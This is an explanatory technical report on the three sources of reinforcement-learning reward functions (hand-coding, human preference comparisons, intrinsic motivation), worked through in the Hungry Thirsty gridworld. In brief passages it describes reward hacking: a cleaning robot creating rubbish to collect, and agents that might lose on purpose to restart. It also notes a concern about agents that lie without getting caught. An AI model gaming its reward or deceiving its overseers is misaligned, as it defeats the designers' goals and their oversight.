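# Hand-coded knowledge, human feedback and intrinsic motivation as sources of reward functions for reinforcement learning

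## Reward functions, their three sources and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or the simulated body of a robot. At each time step it receives a description of the current state and selects an action. The environment then changes state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. The agent learns from these rewards, without being shown the right actions. A training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely in future.

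Researchers usually model this loop as a Markov decision process. In the notation of Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, such a process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution D₀ of starting states, a discount factor γ and a reward function r. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions: in every state it gives each action a probability. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, which is the sum of rewards along its path with later rewards counting for less:

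G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now if γ is 0.99, while at 0.8 a reward only ten steps away counts for 11 per cent. Because the agent maximises the sum of discounted rewards, it may accept a long run of zeros to reach a large reward, or pass up the large reward for a small one available on every step.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) pointed out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement-learning algorithms work the same way whatever the origin of the rewards, provided the rewards are bounded. They considered this a strength because it makes the framework very general, but also a weakness because it leaves open where a reward function should come from. Designers' three main options are to write the function from what they know about the task, fit it to human feedback, or derive it from the agent's own experience.

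### Reward function and task metric

Whoever builds an agent also needs a way of judging the result, and this task metric need not be the same thing as the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automated reward design, illustrates the difference with a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds. The reward function might add up separate payments for reaching the cube, lifting it and holding it. The metric is the share of attempts that end in a successful hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8. The same paper writes the designer's problem as a formula:

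R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], taken over all candidate reward functions R

Here A_M is a learning procedure that trains a policy in environment M under the reward function R, and F is the metric that scores the policy. R affects the score only through training. A reward function is therefore good or bad for a particular learner in a particular environment, and the formula does not guarantee that it stays good when either changes.

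Booth and colleagues explain that designers rarely use the metric itself as the reward function because it often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. An agent that almost never succeeds by accident then has almost nothing to learn from. Designers replace this sparse signal with a dense one that also rewards intermediate progress, a practice known as reward shaping.

The agent's own limits are another reason to use a reward that differs from the metric. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, placed a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid of dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. The bird could detect the worm only on the worm's own square, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. The learning algorithm wrongly assumed that the current observation held all the relevant information. When the agent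 was rewarded only for eating, which was also the metric, it got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function the researchers found combined a modest reward for eating with a large bonus for actions the agent had not tried recently in the same place. With that reward, the agent ate about 409. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claimed more generally that a well-chosen reward can compensate for such limits.

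Once the two functions differ, an agent can score well on one and badly on the other. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) repeats a textbook example in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for each piece of rubbish it collects can earn more by making new rubbish to pick up. This is usually called reward hacking.

### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Hungry Thirsty, a very small test environment, illustrates these distinctions. Singh, Lewis and Barto devised it in 2009 as a 6 × 6 grid in which an agent acted for 75,000 steps without interruption. Booth and colleagues later adapted it to episodes of 200 steps on a 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 grid, and the rules below are from their version.

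Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some of the direct routes. The 12 possible placements put food and water between 3 and 9 steps apart on the 4 × 4 grid, and between 5 and 16 on the 6 × 6 grid. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, eats or drinks. It counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step. Eating works only on the food square, and only if the agent is not thirsty. On every step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking improves it only by allowing the agent to eat.

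The reward function consists of four numbers, written [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The setting [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the metric exactly. Other settings shape the reward. Making b larger than a, for instance, rewards the agent for drinking before it has found food.

### Three sources

The first source is prior knowledge. A designer who understands the task writes the reward function as a formula, a program or a logical rule. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot, from a widely used set of physics tasks, whose reward function adds points for staying up and moving forward and subtracts points for motor effort. The four numbers in Hungry Thirsty are also a hand-coded reward.

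With human feedback, people judge or demonstrate behaviour, and an algorithm learns the reward function from those judgements or demonstrations. For example, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. From many such choices, the algorithm fits a reward model, usually a neural network, that gives higher scores to the clips people preferred. That model then serves as the reward function.

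An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or learning. A simple case is the bonus in the worm experiment for actions the agent hasn't tried recently. This bonus depends on the agent's history and would work the same way if the worms were replaced with coins. Curiosity rewards, which the agent gets for encountering things it predicted badly, are also intrinsic.

Some methods fit more than one source. Two of these are common, and this report classifies them by the kind of object a person has to inspect afterwards. In the first, a language model writes the reward function. Many reward functions are now written this way, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* the result is usually a short Python function, often a weighted sum of a few terms. It counts as prior knowledge because it is as explicit as a function written by a person. In the second, a language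 model stands in for human judges by choosing between clips or supplying demonstrations. A reward model trained on those choices counts as human feedback because it is also fitted to judgements. The same language model can therefore fall under either source, depending on whether it writes code or makes judgements.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) is harder to classify. People first choose measurable quantities that matter for the task, such as the duration and cost of a car journey. An algorithm then collects preferences between pairs of hypothetical journeys and narrows down the weight of each quantity until the weights agree with those preferences. This counts as human feedback because the weights come from people's judgements, but the finished reward is a weighted sum that anyone can read. Hand-coding and human feedback can also share tools. *The Trajectory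 Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents a measure of how well a reward function agrees with human preferences, and uses it both to help practitioners adjust hand-written rewards and to train reward models.

### Other ways to divide the field

Yu and colleagues separate the source of a reward from its mechanism, whereas the three-way division merges them. In their scheme, the source is either human or AI. The mechanism is extrinsic if the reward relates directly to the task and intrinsic if it encourages generally useful behaviour such as exploration. They class most curiosity methods as human in source and intrinsic in mechanism. This is reasonable, because a researcher wrote the curiosity formula, just as a researcher wrote the walker's. The argument for a separate category is that the designer of a curiosity reward need not know anything about the task. The reward also depends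 on what the agent has already seen and learned, so it has to be understood and reused differently.

Singh and colleagues doubted in 2010 that a firm line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and saw a continuum instead. At one end, the rewarded behaviour contributes directly to the designer's metric, as eating does. Towards the other, it contributes through a long and uncertain chain of events, as play does. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the boundary of the body doesn't separate the two kinds of reward either, because the value of food depends on an animal's internal state and things in the outside world set off its curiosity. The reward for drinking in Hungry Thirsty falls in the blurred middle of the range, because drinking helps only by making later eating possible. In the three-way division, this reward is clearly hand-coded,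 since it rests on a designer's knowledge that thirst prevents eating.

In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes draws a different distinction, calling a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all hand-coded rewards and reward models fit this description, and Byrnes names curiosity as one of the rare exceptions. He worries that a behaviorist reward would be the same for an agent that never lies and one that lies but never gets caught. That concern is about future, far more capable systems, but the distinction already matters in practice. Anyone with a recording of an agent can work out its behaviorist reward, but to work out a curiosity reward they would also need to know what the agent had learned by then.

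### What interpretability covers

Devidze defines the interpretability of a reward function as how easily people can understand and diagnose it. That covers reading the function, predicting the behaviour it will produce, and finding its faults. A person may be able to do one of these without the others.

The reward function [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] on the 4 × 4 grid takes seconds to read. The agent earns nothing while it is both hungry and thirsty, half a point while it is only one of the two, and a full point while it is neither. The ranking looks sensible, but predicting what the agent will do takes some arithmetic. An agent that stands at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty collects about 0.45 points per step and never eats. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets there without becoming thirsty on only 39 per cent of its trips (0.9⁹), even if every move succeeds. It then eats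 for about ten steps and has to walk back, earning nothing on the way. Going back and forth brings in roughly 0.4 points per step, so the best policy under this reward function is to stay at the water and go hungry for ever. With the food three steps away, going back and forth brings in about 0.6 points per step, and the agent does what the designer wanted. The half point for an agent that has drunk but not eaten causes the problem, and a designer who tried only the short route would never find it.

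A reward function can have an explicit formula and still be hard to understand. Devidze compares several families of reward functions and rates potential-based shaping, a mathematically well-behaved way of adding intermediate rewards, as not interpretable because it attaches a different number to every combination of state and action. Devidze rates simple rewards, given only for success or for a few subgoals, as more interpretable, but describes a trade-off in which simpler functions give the learner less detailed guidance.

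People cannot understand a reward model by reading its thousands or millions of weights, as they can with the four numbers. They can still feed it examples and look at the scores to test predictions and search for faults. An intrinsic reward may fit on one line and still leave an observer unable to predict where the agent will be in an hour.

### What generalisation covers

A reward function generalises if it still produces the wanted behaviour after something else has changed. Four kinds of change matter, and Hungry Thirsty has an example of each.

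| What is new | Meaning | Example in Hungry Thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| States | Situations that the designer did not consider or the feedback did not cover | Extra squares on a larger grid |
| Dynamics | The same action in the same state has different results | Food moves to another corner, or thirst strikes more often |
| Learner | A different training algorithm or different settings | Another learning rate or discount factor |
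| Task | The designer wants something else | The metric counts steps without thirst |

The reward function [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] fails under new dynamics: it works when the food is near but not when it is far. It can still assign rewards on new squares because it ignores location. In Singh and colleagues' account, a good reward function captures what stays constant across environments, such as the need for water, and leaves the learner to discover what varies, such as the route to it.

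Booth and colleagues give a formal definition of failure that covers the first three rows. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward function r₁ is overfit to some contexts D₁ if policies trained with it score higher on the task metric than policies trained with another reward function r₂ within D₁, but lower across the wider range of contexts D. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The definition needs a fixed metric, so it does not cover the fourth row, where the metric changes.

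A reward function also generalises differently from a policy. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the north-east corner because the food was always there, and someone then moves the food. The old policy fails, but the reward function may still be sound, in which case it would teach a new agent the right route. Byrnes similarly distinguishes a reward function that rewards the wrong thing from an agent whose learned estimates of future reward become wrong in unfamiliar situations. To find out which is at fault, researchers have to train again. In the test for learned rewards, called relearning, researchers freeze the reward model and use it to train a new agent from scratch.

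## How a reward function is built from each source

Hungry Thirsty is small enough that one can build each kind of reward function for it and work out on paper what an agent would learn. The figures below are calculated for the 4 × 4 grid and averaged over many trips between food and water. They assume that every unblocked move succeeds and that the agent has found the best policy for its reward.

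### Writing the function by hand

The simplest hand-coded reward is the sparse success signal, which in Hungry Thirsty is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The designer only needs a way to detect success, but the agent has to drink in one corner and eat in another before it receives any reward.

In 2009 Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 settings of the four numbers and measured how much an agent ate in its lifetime under each. The success signal did very poorly. The best setting was [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5], under which a hungry agent loses 0.05 points per step while thirsty and only 0.01 otherwise. This difference makes drinking worthwhile before the agent has ever eaten. Every setting that beat the best reward function that didn't depend on thirst penalized thirst in this way, but the penalty had to be about the right size. Some settings rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank and hardly ate.

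For larger tasks, designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as speed or height. The simulated walking robot from the previous section is a standard example. According to Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, the documentation page for this robot in a library of test environments, its reward at each step is

r = 1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

The 1 is a bonus for being upright, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and a₁ to a₆ are the torques at the six joints, each between −1 and 1. A walker that moves at 2 metres per second with every motor at half strength receives 1 + 2 − 0.0015 = 2.9985. One that stands still and applies no torque receives 1. The formula shows that the torque penalty can never exceed 0.006, so it hardly matters beside the other two terms. The code also ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 1,000 steps, when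 the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian. An agent that falls therefore loses all the reward it could still have earned. Until the fifth version, even this short function had a bug that gave fallen walkers the bonus for being upright.

The four numbers of Hungry Thirsty fit the same mould. If N is 1 when the agent is not hungry and W is 1 when it is not thirsty, and both are 0 otherwise, the best setting of Singh and colleagues becomes

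r = −0.05 + 1.05N + 0.04W − 0.54NW

The weight on W is the thirst penalty. The last term is needed because the reward for both conditions together is not the sum of the rewards for each.

Theory gives designers little help in choosing the weights, so they tend to set them by experiment. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the researchers wrote to teams that had published self-driving systems, and eight described how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight had written a linear function, trained an agent, looked at the result and changed the weights or features until the behaviour satisfied them. Of the ten publications the researchers examined closely, only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without those details, a reader cannot work out which behaviour earns the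 highest return.

#### Shaping terms

A designer who already has a reward function can add a shaping term to it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a particular form of shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number for how promising it is, and adds to the reward of each step

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The agent thus earns points when it moves to a more promising state and loses them when it falls back. Unlike other additions, a term of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

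If Φ is 0.5 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, and γ is 0.99, drinking adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495 to the reward. Each later step without thirst subtracts 0.005, and becoming thirsty again subtracts 0.5. An agent that waits at the water and drinks whenever it can loses about 0.05 points per round, so it has no reason to stay. The reward function [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] failed because it gave half a point for every step without thirst, which the agent could collect forever.

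The potential Φ can encode more knowledge. If Φ is minus one tenth of the distance to the water, a thirsty agent gets a signal on nearly every step, but the designer has to know where the water is. A potential written for one map will mislead the agent on a map where the water is elsewhere, at least until the agent learns to give the signal less weight.

#### Reward machines

In some tasks, the right reward depends on what happened earlier. An agent delivering coffee to an office, for example, should be rewarded for entering only if it already has the coffee, and its location alone doesn't show whether it does. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) handles such tasks with a small automaton that tracks the stage the agent has reached. The automaton has a finite set of states connected by arrows. Each arrow has a condition and, in the simple version, a numerical reward. A separate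 piece of code, the labelling function, detects the events used in these conditions, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine".

After each action, the labelling function lists the events that are now true. The machine follows the arrow whose condition fits those events, and the agent receives the number on that arrow as its reward. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, the agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on a decoration in either state, the episode ends with no reward. The policy needs the machine's state as an input because the right move from a square depends on whether the agent has the coffee.

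A machine for Hungry Thirsty needs two states:

| Machine state | What happens | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs water | The agent drinks | Can eat | 0.1 |
| Can eat | The agent eats and stays free of thirst | Can eat | 1 |
| Can eat | The agent becomes thirsty | Needs water | 1 if it also ate on this step, otherwise 0 |

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. An agent that waits at the water now earns 0.1 about once every 11 steps, or 0.009 per step. One that goes back and forth to food nine steps away earns more than 0.2 per step, so the best policy is to fetch the food. Waiting at the water would become the better choice only if the reward for drinking rose to several points.

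These two states copy the thirst signal that the agent already observes. The reward machine would be necessary if the agent could not sense thirst, or if the designer wanted it to visit the corners in a fixed order. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, it can also reward patterns in the agent's history, if a regular expression can describe them. Regular expressions can describe sequences, loops and alternatives but cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can base rewards on how many times the agent has visited a state.

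Usually the agent sees only the rewards it receives, not the function that produces them. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since a person had to program the function anyway. An agent with access to the reward machine can split the task into stages and learn each separately. It can also use one experience to calculate what the same action would have earned in every other machine state. People can read the machine's structure too, although the diagram is only as reliable as the labelling function it depends on.

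### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

All these methods require someone to put the goal into a formula. People often recognise good behaviour without being able to do that. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Asking a person to score every step would avoid the formula, but an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on people's choices between clips. Three processes run side by side:

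1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improves its policy with rewards from the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour. A person watches both and chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far, except for the pairs that people declined to compare.

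The reward model gives a number to each step, while the person judges a whole clip. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores, connects the two. Let R(A) be the sum of the model's rewards over clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

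Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

#### One comparison in numbers

Suppose the reward model for Hungry Thirsty is a table of four numbers, currently [0, 0, 1, 1]. Two five-step clips show an agent that is never thirsty. It eats on three steps in clip A and on two in clip B. The returns are 3 and 2, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73 per cent.

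The loss measures how badly the prediction missed. It is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person chooses B. Training changes the four values in the direction that lowers the loss. After a choice of A, with a learning rate of 0.1, the value for being neither hungry nor thirsty rises by 0.027 and the value for being hungry but not thirsty falls by the same amount. The other two values don't change because neither clip contained those conditions, so the model learns nothing about situations that never appear in a comparison.

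The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' returns. Adding ten points to every step would therefore leave predictions for clips of equal length unchanged, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to an average of zero. The larger the difference, the more consistently people are expected to choose the clip with the higher return. With returns of 6 and 4, they would be expected to choose it 88 per cent of the time. If the difference is large enough, the formula gives them almost no chance of choosing the other clip, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers a prediction of 73 per cent to 71.

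Comparisons can also produce unintended shaping. Suppose one clip shows a thirsty agent walking to the water and drinking, and another shows it standing at the food and trying in vain to eat. The agent is hungry throughout both clips, so [0, 0, 1, 1] gives each a return of 0 and predicts that people will choose them equally often. Most people would choose the clip with the drink, and training would then raise the value of being hungry but not thirsty. If it rose too far, the agent would settle at the water, as it did under [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. People who see only five-step clips may not notice the problem, because a trip to food nine steps away doesn't fit in one.

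#### How many judgements the experiments needed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward functions from the agent. Most judges were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

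| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed; better than the real reward on one game, no progress past the first level on another |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| A two-legged running robot on one leg | 800 | Forward movement on one leg |
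| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Level with traffic for much of the episode |

The last three tasks had no existing reward function, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They collected the 900 comparisons for the backflip in less than an hour. The robotics results with human judges come from one run per task, so the comparison with the real reward is rough.

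In the racing game Enduro, the judges in effect shaped the reward by favouring any progress towards overtaking another car. This taught the agent more than the game's own score, which random driving rarely increases. The judges of a four-legged robot in effect did the same when they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this instruction worked better than the bonus for standing in the hand-coded reward. But in the game Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

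Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the judgements, averaged their outputs and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Collecting new comparisons throughout training mattered more. When the researchers collected all judgements at the start, the reward model learned only from the unskilled behaviour of an agent early in training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. New comparisons correct the reward model on the behaviour the current agent produces, so the final reward model depends on the agent it was trained alongside.

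The judges also have to be able to see whatever the reward depends on. The original robotics tasks penalise large torques, as the walker's reward does, but torque is invisible in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their versions of the tasks because it could not reflect the preferences of people watching videos.

#### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behaviour and searches for a reward function that explains them. Suppose a person steers the Hungry Thirsty agent to the water, then to the food, and back when it becomes thirsty. An algorithm proposes four numbers, works out the best policy for them, compares that policy with the demonstration and adjusts the numbers until no other behaviour would earn more than the demonstrated one. The settings [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 2, 2] both pass this test, as does [0, 0, 0, 0], under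 which all behaviour is equally good, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats this method as a central example of reward learning and catalogues the changes to a reward function that a given kind of data cannot reveal. The method also requires someone who can perform the task, and few people could steer the joints of a four-legged robot well enough to demonstrate a walk.

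### Rewards for novelty and surprise

The designer of an intrinsic reward decides what kind of experience is valuable in general and writes a formula that rewards it. Some researchers also use the term for an extra reward that an algorithm tunes to increase the agent's task reward, as *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) does in the Hungry Thirsty environment. That method needs a task reward, but an agent can compute the rewards below without one.

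The simplest is a count bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list two common versions:

i = 1/n(s) or i = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. With the square root, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Over a hundred visits to one state the agent collects about 18.6 points with the square root and 5.2 without it, so the choice determines how long a familiar place remains worth a visit.

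The 4 × 4 grid has 34 possible states. The agent can be hungry on any of the 16 squares, thirsty or not, which makes 32 states. It can be not hungry only on the food square, again thirsty or not, which adds two. To visit every state, it has to find the water, drink, find the food and eat, so pursuing the bonus takes it through the whole task once. Afterwards, the bonus rewards eating no more than standing in an empty corner. If the agent visited all 34 states equally often, it would be not hungry on about 6 per cent of steps.

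Counting visits is of little use when states rarely repeat. Almost every camera image is new, so nearly every count would be one. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by using a statistical model of what the agent has seen, so that an image's count also reflects earlier visits to similar images.

#### Prediction error

For a curiosity reward, the agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The reward is the size of the prediction error. As the model improves, familiar situations give less reward, and the agent moves on to less familiar ones.

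Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why the agent should not predict raw images. An agent that watches leaves move in the wind can never predict each pixel, so it would stay curious about the leaves forever. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module first learns which parts of an image matter. One network turns each image into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and training pushes it to keep whatever helps a second network guess which action the agent took between two images. Moving leaves contain no clue about the action, so the network has no reason to represent them. The forward model then predicts the features of the next image, φ̂(s′), and the reward is

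i = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists, and η sets the scale. The agent trains all the networks while it explores.

Hungry Thirsty shows how a reward for prediction error can go wrong. A forward model soon learns how the agent moves and what eating and drinking do, but it can never learn to predict when the agent will become thirsty. On each step when the agent is not thirsty, the best prediction is a 10 per cent chance of thirst, which gives an average squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. Once thirsty, the agent stays thirsty until it drinks, so the model can predict its thirst without error. An agent with this reward would therefore stay at the water and drink as soon as it became thirsty, because only the steps without thirst keep producing reward. This is also the best policy under the reward function [0, 0.5,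 0.5, 1], even though the prediction-error formula contains no reference to water.

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stops in front of a screen full of static. Burda and colleagues saw a version of it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, and an agent with a forward model moved back and forth at the border between two rooms because it could not predict which room it would end up in. Pathak and colleagues' features remove noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but they would probably keep thirst, because its disappearance shows that the agent has just drunk.

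Another remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which predictions improve:

i = error of an older model − error of the current model

In Hungry Thirsty, a reward for learning progress falls to zero once the model has learned that the chance of becoming thirsty is 10 per cent, although thirst remains as unpredictable as before. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes two methods that have appeared since. One compares the current model with a slowly updated copy. The other learns what error to expect and rewards deviations from it.

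#### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent something to predict that contains no chance. They create a target network f with random weights and never train it. For any observation it outputs an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. A second network, the predictor f̂, learns to copy those outputs for the observations that the agent encounters. The reward is the predictor's remaining error on the new observation:

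i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless in themselves, but the error in predicting them indicates how familiar an input is, because a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. Burda and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and the error on new pictures of that digit fell as the number of examples grew.

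In Hungry Thirsty, the predictor would gradually learn the target's output for all 34 states, and the reward would fade everywhere, including at the onset of thirst. This reward resembles a count bonus without requiring counts, but it is harder to interpret. Under the square-root rule, a bonus of 0.1 means exactly 100 visits. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error in random network distillation is a distance in an arbitrary space, and that how fast it shrinks depends on how the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the method needs a suitable random starting network and that the signal can disappear once the predictor has adapted well enough.

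### Rewards for influence and distinct skills

Novelty wears off, but an agent can also value a lasting property of its situation. Empowerment measures how much influence the agent's actions have on what it will sense later. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it for a state s as

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. The agent does not have to act on the maximizing distribution, which only serves to measure its options. If each action leads with certainty to a different result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results. If all actions lead to the same result, it is zero. A common extension considers sequences of n actions, fixed in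 advance, and the final state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far.

On a Hungry Thirsty square with no walls around it, the agent can reach four neighbouring squares or stay put, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a corner it has only three outcomes, or 1.6 bits. If the agent also senses hunger, eating adds a fourth outcome at the food square when it isn't thirsty, which raises the value there to 2 bits, still less than in the open. An agent that maximised one-step empowerment would therefore stand on an open square and avoid both food and water. Longer action sequences could change the ranking, because the agent can eat when it isn't thirsty. *Empowerment* warns that the agent will not seek out a goal state that gives it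 little influence.

The choice of sensor also affects the result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor in the formula as a matrix that selects which parts of the future count. The computation is also difficult, because the agent has to solve a maximisation problem for every state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too computationally demanding for a robot to run while it acts.

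#### Skill discovery

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use mutual information to learn a whole set of behaviours at once. At the start of each episode, the system draws a skill number z at random, and the policy receives it along with the state. A second network, the discriminator q, looks at the state and guesses which skill is active. The reward is

r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

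where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of 0.9, the agent earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.25 = 1.28. A mere guess at 0.25 earns it nothing, and 0.05 costs it 1.61. The agent does well by going where the other skills do not go, and the discriminator improves at the same time.

The formula follows from a broader objective:

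I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

H is entropy, a measure of randomness. The first term is higher when the state reveals the skill. The remaining terms together favour skills that act as randomly as possible and differ from one another in the states they reach, since an outside observer cannot see actions that change nothing. To remain recognisable while acting randomly, a skill has to stay in states far from those the other skills reach. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the first term as the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

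"Diversity Is All You Need" derives the exact best solution for gridworlds, in which the skills divide the states evenly and each skill spreads its time evenly over its share. If the discriminator sees only the location, four skills on the 4 × 4 grid would take four squares each. One skill's share would include the food square, but the agent would have no reason to eat there. A designer who wanted it to eat would still have to pick that skill and train it further with a task reward.

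### Weighing an intrinsic reward against a task reward

Researchers often use an intrinsic reward to help an agent find a task reward, and add the two:

r = w_E × e + w_I × i

where e is the task reward and i the intrinsic one. Burda and colleagues used weights of 2 and 1 in Montezuma's Revenge. With these weights and a square-root count bonus in Hungry Thirsty, a first visit to an empty square earns 1 and a first meal earns 3. By the hundredth visit the empty square is worth 0.1 and a meal 2.1, so the agent explores early on and then concentrates on food.

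An intrinsic bonus that does not fade can outweigh the task reward. In Hungry Thirsty, with raw prediction error as the bonus and food nine steps from the water, the agent has to choose between staying at the water, where becoming thirsty produces prediction error, and going to eat. If the task reward has a weight of 1, the best policy changes from fetching food to waiting at the water when the weight on prediction error reaches about seven or eight. This threshold is not apparent from the reward formula, and it would be different if the food were three steps away.

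The weights are also hard to set because prediction errors differ in size between environments and shrink during training. Burda and colleagues divided the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much its returns varied, so that the same weights could work in different games. They also estimated the future return from each reward separately, then added the two estimates. This let them use a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's score, since points may be hundreds of steps away, and 0.99 for novelty.

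Separate estimates also make it possible to handle the end of a game differently for each reward. For novelty, Burda and colleagues included discoveries in later games. Otherwise the agent would be too reluctant to risk a jump towards an unknown room, because a failed jump would end all future novelty. For the score, they counted only points from the current game, since an agent might otherwise collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and start again.

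### What the designer has to supply

To hand-code a reward, the designer supplies features, weights and code that reliably detects the features. The designer must know what success looks like and which intermediate steps lead to it. With human feedback, people supply judgements or demonstrations, but the designer still writes their instructions, sets the length of the clips they judge and decides what the reward model can observe. For an intrinsic reward, the designer decides what is worth learning about, such as places the agent has rarely seen or events it can influence, and chooses the features or sensors the agent uses to measure this. If there is also a task reward, the designer must weight the intrinsic reward against it.

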